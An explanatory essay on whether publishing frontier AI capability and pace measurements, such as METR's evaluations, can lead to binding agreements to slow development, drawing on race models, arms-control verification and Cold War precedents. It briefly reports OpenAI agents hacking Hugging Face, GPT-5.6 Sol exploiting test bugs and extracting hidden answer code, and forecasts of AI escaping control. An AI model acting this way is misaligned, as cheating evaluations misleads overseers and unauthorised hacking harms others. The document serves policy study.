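# Public disclosure of frontier AI capabilities and its effect on agreements to slow development

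## What is disclosed, to whom, and how it could lead to a binding limit

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In 2025 and 2026, these companies and the outside groups that test their models published more and more about what the models can do and how quickly they improve. Some of this is ordinary marketing, but some rests on the hope of many people in AI safety that the public and governments would support agreements to slow AI if they knew how fast it is advancing and how little time may remain before it escapes human control.

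The hope that disclosure will lead to a binding limit combines a claim about AI with a prediction about politics, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. AI could advance as fast as the most alarmed researchers fear while voters remain more worried about other things, such as rent. A mistaken measurement could also frighten legislators into passing a limit they later regret.

Most of the proposals are for pacing, which means slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview from the Council on Foreign Relations, attributed the preference for pacing over a pause to a fatalistic belief in the industry that if people can invent the technology, someone eventually will. An agreement to pace is a form of negotiated restraint, a limit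 that two or more parties accept on condition that the others do too, or that a legislature imposes on all of them. The limit is binding only if a law, treaty or contract sets consequences for breaking it.

### Five kinds of disclosure

Capability disclosure means publishing what a model can do. In September 2026, the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, summarised its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a public contest in AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before it appeared in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model.

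Pace disclosure covers how fast AI development is moving. The most discussed example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, again with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had guessed much higher in informal polls, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the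 same amount. Developers also publish their own pace measures, such as the share of Anthropic's research that its model Claude leads, or OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen.

An incident disclosure is an account of harmful or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published one after a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models, in the summer of 2026.

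Developers also publish safety plans, which set out what they will do when their models reach a given level of capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In a comment Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR compared that policy with the November assessment and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She could make the comparison only because both the plan and a measurement existed, and without a measurement outsiders cannot hold a company to its plan.

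Forecasts of the time remaining are the least like measurements, because they combine measured trends with assumptions about what happens when those trends continue. Two people can accept every published number and still arrive at dates years apart. The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon afterwards surpassing their makers.

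### The public, governments and rivals

METR's staff set out in 2023 to help the public and policymakers understand the pace of AI progress, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its own figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, argues that public discussion needs information about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, and that rules should therefore require AI labs to track and report signs of it.

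Rival developers read the same documents, which limits what the other two audiences get. Anthropic used its right to redact METR's November assessment to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would best persuade a sceptical reader may well be the ones most useful to a competitor. METR conceded that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Ramez Naam, who is sceptical of fast timelines, called the redactions irresponsible in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and held up OpenAI's more detailed figures as the standard to match. A confidential report to a government could avoid part of this problem, but it would not inform voters.

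Investors read the figures too. The Indian Express described METR's best-known chart as an obsession on Wall Street and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had competed to top it.

### Four steps from a published fact to a limit

For a disclosure to end in a binding limit, four things have to happen:

1. The audience believes the disclosure.
2. Belief becomes demand for restraint, strong enough to move officials or companies.
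3. The parties agree on a limit.
4. The limit is binding, and outsiders verify that the parties keep it.

Belief is the easiest of these to study. Researchers can compare people who saw a figure with people who did not, or ask the same people before and after. They need to ask about specific claims, because a question about whether AI worries people would not show which claims someone believes. Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that METR's November assessment had moved him strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting a runaway acceleration afterwards. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. A reader could therefore accept that progress has sped up and still doubt that AI is the main cause.

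Evidence of demand for a slowdown has to involve giving something up. A legislator who sacrifices votes to back a bill, or a company that forgoes a profitable release, has shown more than a respondent who tells a pollster that AI should slow down. The demand also has to be for a slowdown specifically, since someone who learns that AI is advancing quickly may want their own side to go faster. And it competes with other issues for attention. METR's assessment came out in the week of the American midterm elections, which dominated the news.

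The evidence for an agreement is a text that names the limit, the parties and the conditions. In September 2026 the heads of rival companies endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "pacing the frontier", but none of them accepted a specific limit by doing so. Martin describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which made a unilateral slowdown expensive even for executives who wanted one.

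A binding limit needs both a penalty and somebody able to detect a breach. A threshold in a company's own policy carries no penalty unless a law or contract attaches one. As for detection, METR's access still depends on company policy, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which makes them embedded evaluators, outside experts who check a developer's safety practices from within. Mother Jones judged that this arrangement gives them far less independence than bank examiners must have.

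When politicians act a month after a company publishes something alarming, the timing is weak evidence that the publication caused the action. Martin, for example, attributes the shift in opinion in September 2026 to Amodei's essay, the Hugging Face hack, an Anthropic report on attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research, and a slower build-up of warnings and personal experience with AI. These overlapped, so their effects cannot be separated by timing alone.

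A desire for restraint can also lead to disclosure, because people who already want restraint choose what to publish and when. Amodei called for slower progress before METR's findings about his company came out, so the call and the decision to let METR in may both have come from the same earlier worry. Disclosure also doesn't always lead to restraint. METR's chart had been public since March 2025, and for much of that time people most visibly used it to argue for building more data centres.

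Better evidence would be an official citing the disclosure in a bill or in private records, or a change of position that begins after the disclosure and before the next large event. It would also help to find a comparable audience that missed the news and did not change its position. Experiments can isolate the effect of information on belief and, to some extent, on demand. There are too few cases of agreements and enforcement for experiments, so researchers can only reconstruct from documents who knew what and what reasons they gave.

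### METR's time horizon

The chart on Wall Street's screens plots the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the AI works, and agents usually finish the tasks they are capable of several times faster than people.

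To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon, and β a number for how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting t equal to h gives one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β is 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The success rate that a commentator picks therefore changes the headline a good deal.

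*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's November 2026 update of the plot showed a doubling time of four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

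METR's time horizon estimates are least reliable for the most capable models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot, and it was running out of tasks that the best models of 2026 could not do. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it attached a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

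Cheating can also make a model's capabilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs with cheating, so METR did not have much confidence in any single number.

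Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that all the tasks are software tasks. He is right that the chart shows little about reliability. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR largely agrees with its critics that the tasks are narrow. They are self-contained and scored automatically, and METR compares the results to those of a new hire with no context rather than an experienced employee.

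In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tried to fix the way model capabilities are measured by using much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but that the models were weaker at work that required judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

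Results from work inside the companies are different again. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam estimates the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success, adjusting for ambiguous instructions and broken tools, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. An advocate can therefore truthfully say that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of tasks that take hours, while a sceptic can truthfully say that they are dependable only on tasks that take minutes.

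### How much time may remain

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones, which gathered these statements, called the six-month scenario an outlier. It reported that even people who fear such outcomes usually expect them in a few years, whereas those with the most extreme fears once expected them in perhaps a decade.

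These people belong to a small circle, several of them know each other well, and they are reacting to much the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than the same number of independent forecasts would. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment and that it had no confidence in the conclusion.

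Part of the disagreement is about whether advances in AI speed up further AI research. Davidson divides this feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. But at the second stage, a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit research, however much labour the AI supplies.

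The forecasts also depend on which measurement is extrapolated. Naam calculates that estimates from METR's chart of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success are 33 times longer than the tasks it can handle inside OpenAI. If the horizon on real work doubled every four months, AI would close that gap, about five doublings, in 20 months. At seven months per doubling, it would take nearly three years. On those assumptions, his correction delays the alarming dates but doesn't remove them. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, and if that continues, the gap will keep widening. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for either conclusion, especially since researchers may hand over harder work as their tools improve, which would hide some of the progress.

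Almost no treaty can be negotiated in six months, so an official who wanted a limit would be left with only emergency measures. Several years would allow time for a negotiation but also make it easier to put off.

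## When knowing a rival's capabilities helps restraint and when it feeds a race

A developer deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do, and what it learns about them can encourage or discourage it. Winning may become less attractive if the developer learns that the technology is dangerous, but slowing down may look foolish when a rival is known to be only weeks behind.

### A game with two developers

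Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs to one of them, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| Its own choice | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival paces and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, though both would have got 4 by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin saw among the AI companies.

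If racing alone is worth only 3, the better choice depends on p, the chance that the rival will pace. Pacing is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to p + 2. Pacing is at least as good when

4p ≥ p + 2

so p has to be at least two thirds. Two developers that trust each other will both pace and two that don't will both race, even if nothing else about their situations differs.

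Disclosing danger can lower the value of racing alone from 5 to 3, because being first is worth less to a developer that learns its own best system might escape its control. But this drop isn't enough by itself to make pacing the better choice. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race still gets 2.5 on average by racing and only 2 by pacing. Disclosure also gives a developer a reason to pace only if the danger comes from its own racing. A rival's system that could harm everyone would harm the developer as much if it paced as if it raced, so learning about that system is a reason to want an agreement but not to pace without one.

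Disclosure of a rival's conduct, such as an outsider's confirmation that it has postponed a training run, can raise p above two thirds. That makes no difference while racing alone is worth 5, because even a developer that is certain its rival will pace gets more by racing.

Disclosing a near tie or a large prize can raise the value of racing again. If racing alone is worth T, holding back makes sense only if the probability p that the rival will also hold back is at least 2/(6 − T). When T is 3.5, a developer needs to be 80% sure of its rival, and when T is 4, it needs to be certain, so a modest increase in the prize can make even a high level of trust insufficient.

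The same document can both encourage restraint and feed a race. If an evaluation shows that a model breaks into computer systems better than most experts, rivals and governments learn that such a model is dangerous, but also how valuable it would be to them. The effect also depends on who else has read the document. A developer that hears of a danger in a private briefing may keep racing because it doubts that its rival knows about it, and publication removes that doubt.

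Trust is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose there are four, and one of them racing is enough to spoil the benefits of pacing for the rest. If a developer thinks each of its three rivals has an independent 80% chance of pacing, it should expect only a 51% chance that all three will. But developers choose again with every new model, so they can respond to a rival's broken promise the next time. This makes pacing easier to sustain if they can see what the rival did.

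### Models of a race

In practice a developer also chooses how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

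A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. When µ is high, skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

The probability of disaster depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these figures:

| Enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
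|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones can be careful. The stronger team wins, so the risk is high only when both are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader gives up just enough safety to stop the runner-up from overtaking it, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

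According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but Armstrong and colleagues note in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are low, as in the last row of the table. In 2013 they thought that teams did not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now test their models before release, so they choose between private and public information, and neither is always safer in the paper's model.

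Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model two states compete, and a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. When m is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners buys little, and both states stay careful.

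Publishing capabilities reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart in capability, but it leads states that discover they are close to sacrifice safety to win. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In the paper's main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information becomes the riskier condition once m passes 6.

The effect of disclosure on an AI race therefore depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and high where a technology builds on an existing one or where states are confident of rapid progress. By that test, frontier AI looks fairly decisive, since each model builds on the last and the trend in METR's time horizon has been steady. They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk. Their example, the excitement over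 large language models, looks weaker now than it did in 2023.

Four historical cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The satellite race is an example of a close, public contest. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have stayed out of the race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

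One case for each combination of gap and secrecy can illustrate the model but not test it, and some of the cases have other explanations. For example, countries that joined the treaty received civilian nuclear technology and risked international retaliation if they built a bomb, so knowing they were behind was only one of their reasons for restraint.

Several assumptions in both models fit AI developers badly:

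- One team wins, once. AI companies sell competing models side by side and release new ones every few months, so falling behind is rarely final.
- Safety always costs speed. Some safety work makes a model more reliable and easier to sell.
- In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without anybody having won a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worked out a version in which the loser's safety counts, and there both states spend less on safety, because part of the benefit goes to the rival.
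- Capability is fixed before the race begins. AI companies raise money on the strength of their results, so publishing a result can increase the capability it describes.
- Public information is complete and accurate. METR's time horizons are very imprecise for the best models, and two developers with measurements that vague could each believe that they were behind.

People can also interpret the same facts differently. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another, and that even officials within one government have different views of what is uncertain.

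### Whether disclosure speeds up the race

People who publish capability figures to slow AI down may speed it up instead. Developers may learn from the figures that a rival is close, or learn something about how the leader got ahead. Investors may conclude that there is a lot to gain, as they already have from METR's chart. OpenAI has said that some of its own figures help competitors.

One reply is that secrecy feeds races too. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have avoided the missile build-up if it had credibly disclosed its capabilities. They also cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In both cases the truth would have been reassuring, but if two AI developers really are close in capability, accurate figures will confirm their fears.

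Another reply is that the danger depends on what a developer discloses. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treats openness as several separate choices. Publishing source code and scientific methods lets more developers reach the frontier and narrows the gaps between them, which can leave the leader unable to pause. If making a working system safe takes another six months, a leader with a shorter lead has to skip the safety work or let a less careful developer overtake it. A narrow lead also rules out safety measures that make an AI slower or less capable, even temporarily.

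Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favours openness about goals, since developers that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush. He concludes that openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect". It lets governments and the public prepare, and shows a government where it would have to intervene, but in some models it makes the race worse.

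This distinction is useful but hard to maintain in practice. Although a test score reveals little about how a developer trained its model, an explanation of why research has sped up can reveal a great deal, which was Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's assessment.

Rivals can also learn about a competitor's capabilities by testing its products and hiring its staff. Bostrom describes the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. Voters and most legislators lack these sources, so they often learn more from a published capability figure than a rival does. This is less true of systems a developer uses only internally.

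The most important reply is that in both models of a race, the teams choose how much safety to sacrifice but can't negotiate an agreement about it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research, but expect information to play a different role in agreements because each side could make its behaviour depend on the other's.

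*The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which a laggard gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, it works only for some sizes of the gap between the rivals, so they would need to know roughly how far apart they were to tell whether it would work. A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Disclosing a wide gap would then do little harm, but helping the laggard catch up could do a lot.

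The objection is therefore strongest when the leading developers are close and a disclosure contains methods that others can copy. It is weaker when a disclosure concerns conduct or safety, or when rivals have already discovered the capability themselves. These conclusions are theoretical, since none of the models uses data from AI companies.

### Inspection can expose too much

Once developers are willing to slow down, each needs a way to know that the others are doing so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the need to check compliance is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage from what it learns. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides can't make a deal even when both would be better off with one.

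In their model one state may arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt. S is the total value the deal saves, which the other side can use to reward compliance. G is the gain from having armed rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt.

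Suppose that S is 5, G is 20 and k is 1. If secret arming has a 20% chance of success, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success rises to 25% and nothing else changes, the chance of detection has to reach 73%. The faster a side can cheat, the more closely the other has to watch it, and the more the inspectors are likely to learn.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and among the great powers between the world wars. Iraq obstructed inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors in his palaces would help the United States overthrow him, and American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain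 resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly stocked its forces were.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for a treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. American officials first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept this themselves. They settled for more limited inspections, which included a sensor at a factory that showed whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

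The missile treaty also shows how hard it is to tell in advance whether a trade-off is too severe. The Soviet position changed partly because political leaders decided that their generals were protecting incompetence rather than military strength. Outsiders would likewise struggle to tell whether a developer that refuses inspection has valuable secrets or only wants to avoid embarrassment.

Whether an AI agreement could be verified without exposing secrets would depend on what it limited. Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, so outsiders could check some limits on computing power from a distance. A limit on how a developer conducts its research would require inspectors to see the research, which is what its rivals most want to know about. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect each side and report only whether it was complying. Embedded evaluators could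 play that role between companies if both sides trusted them not to leak. That trust may be hard to establish, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

Restraint is easier among companies than among states in one respect. A government can require every company under its jurisdiction to admit inspectors and can punish leaks, while no authority can force two rival states to accept inspection. The original problem therefore remains between the American and Chinese governments.

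### Why a public promise may carry more weight

A developer could also try to convince its rivals by making a promise in public. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, explains why this might work for governments. In his model of a crisis, each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home, called audience costs, which grows as the public confrontation continues. A bluffing leader has reason to avoid that penalty, so public escalation helps an opponent learn what the leader really wants. The penalty for abandoning a private threat is much smaller.

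The same reasoning can change the game between the two developers. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5, and that a developer that breaks a public promise to pace loses 2 through angry customers, departing staff and hostile politicians. Racing now gives it 3 if its rival paces and 0 if its rival races, while pacing gives it 4 and 0. It therefore gains nothing by racing, however little it trusts its rival. But the public may forgive a company that says its rival raced first, and that excuse is easy to make if the company promised to pace only if others did. The penalty then applies only when the rival paces, so racing gives the developer 3 or 2, and it again needs two-thirds confidence that its rival will pace.

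Researchers have since questioned how well audience costs work even in the crises for which Fearon designed the model. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* describes continuing debates over how much audiences punish leaders for backing down and how to measure this. Measurement is hard partly because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid incurring it, so the largest penalties may never appear in the historical record. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* discusses a 2007 study by Michael Tomz, which found that leaders face higher audience costs for backing down once a conflict has begun. Fearon's model requires that leaders can control the size of these costs before fighting starts, but Tomz found no evidence that presidents could.

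The idea is even harder to apply to AI companies. Fearon wrote about leaders who threaten to fight, whereas a developer that breaks a promise to pace its work does something bolder than it promised. Customers may welcome the better product, shareholders may reward the company for releasing it, and voters who want their country to lead in AI may not object. The audience would have to care about restraint for its own sake, or at least about honesty, and be able to see that the company had broken its word. The chief executives who endorsed "pacing the frontier" in September 2026 named no limit, so nobody could show that any of them had exceeded one.

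## Nuclear fallout, Sputnik and the ozone hole

Three times during the Cold War, news about a technology alarmed much of the world and governments had to respond. After people learned that nuclear tests were contaminating their food, governments eventually signed a treaty banning some of the tests. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, the United States built missiles. After scientists warned that common chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals and later to end it.

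### Fallout reaches the public

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15. The wind also shifted, and fallout reached 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, according to *The Bravo Accident*. One of the fishermen later died. On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency in charge of the tests, announced that some Americans and islanders had been unexpectedly exposed to radioactivity and were well. The fishermen's exposure became public only after they returned home sick and the Japanese press reported it. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations, a history of science magazine, that Bravo made people realise that contamination could reach them through food, water and air.

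The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, but its own internal studies raised doubts, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The main worry was strontium-90, a radioactive substance the body stores in bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. In 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

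Starting in December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth, eventually about 320,000, to measure how much strontium-90 children were absorbing. The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that levels had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s. According to *Baby Tooth Survey*, an article in the online encyclopedia WordDisk, the findings helped convince President Kennedy to sign the treaty.

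The dates support only part of this story. The United States and the Soviet Union had already paused testing when the collection began. The survey's best-known finding, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, came after the treaty, because children born in 1963 lost those teeth years later. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented early results when he testified to the Senate in favour of the treaty. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) say the survey played an important role in ratification.

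### From fear to demand

In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, grew to 150 chapters, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. One of its advertisements showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the pause in testing to continue, as Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy*.

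Private records show that officials also cared about public opinion, especially abroad. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he thought a moratorium could put the Soviets on the spot. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better bombs were worth the country's moral isolation. He feared losing Japan, West Germany and Britain as allies. These documents are better evidence of the influence of public opinion than the timing of protests, because they record the reasons officials gave each other.

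Fear of fallout may have influenced American voters less than the campaigners believed. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed 42 national polls on testing and found that most people opposed stopping American tests alone but supported an agreement that would stop Soviet tests as well. Only one survey, taken during the moratorium, found a majority against American tests in the atmosphere. By 1961 most people wanted these tests to resume, even before the Soviet Union resumed its own. Boyer's 77% fits this pattern reasonably well, because in 1959 both sides had suspended testing.

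Graham concludes that fear of fallout played a limited role in public opinion and government decisions. He partly blames the campaigners for the outcome, because their focus on fallout and the moratorium obscured the strong support for a mutual ban. Kennedy learned how strong that support was only after he had decided to negotiate a more limited treaty. The polls can't rule out that fallout made voters care about testing in the first place, and Graham accepts that it helped start the public debate.

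He also compared opinion with decisions in four arms control efforts between 1945 and 1980. Support below 50% rarely influenced officials. At 60 to 69% it could prevail over powerful government agencies, and above 70% it deterred opponents from resisting. Four cases in one country are weak evidence for such exact thresholds, but the test ban fits them. In July 1963, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported support above the highest threshold, and the Senate approved the treaty that September by 80 votes to 19.

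*Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which 21.5% of men and 47.3% of women had no opinion of the treaty or hadn't heard of it. Only about 13% of men and of women opposed it, so the treaty could pass even though about a third of the public had no view of it.

### Why the ban covered only some tests

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could cheat on a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the moratorium began that autumn.

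Eisenhower had another reason to stop testing. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told him that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon. A limit would help preserve that lead. Public alarm and self-interest both favored stopping, so the offer alone doesn't show which mattered more.

A mistaken disclosure then damaged the talks. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced that underground explosions would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviet delegation called the announcement a diversion, and Dulles worried that it would look like a breach of faith. The Air Force office behind the new analysis had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that no one found the error for several years. Publishing the conclusion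 while hiding the data had made the mistake hard to correct, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment carry the same risk.

The two sides never agreed on inspections. For some time the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet Union never offered more than three and sometimes offered none. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which clearly illustrates the trade-off between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

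No treaty required the moratorium, and it ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed within weeks. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

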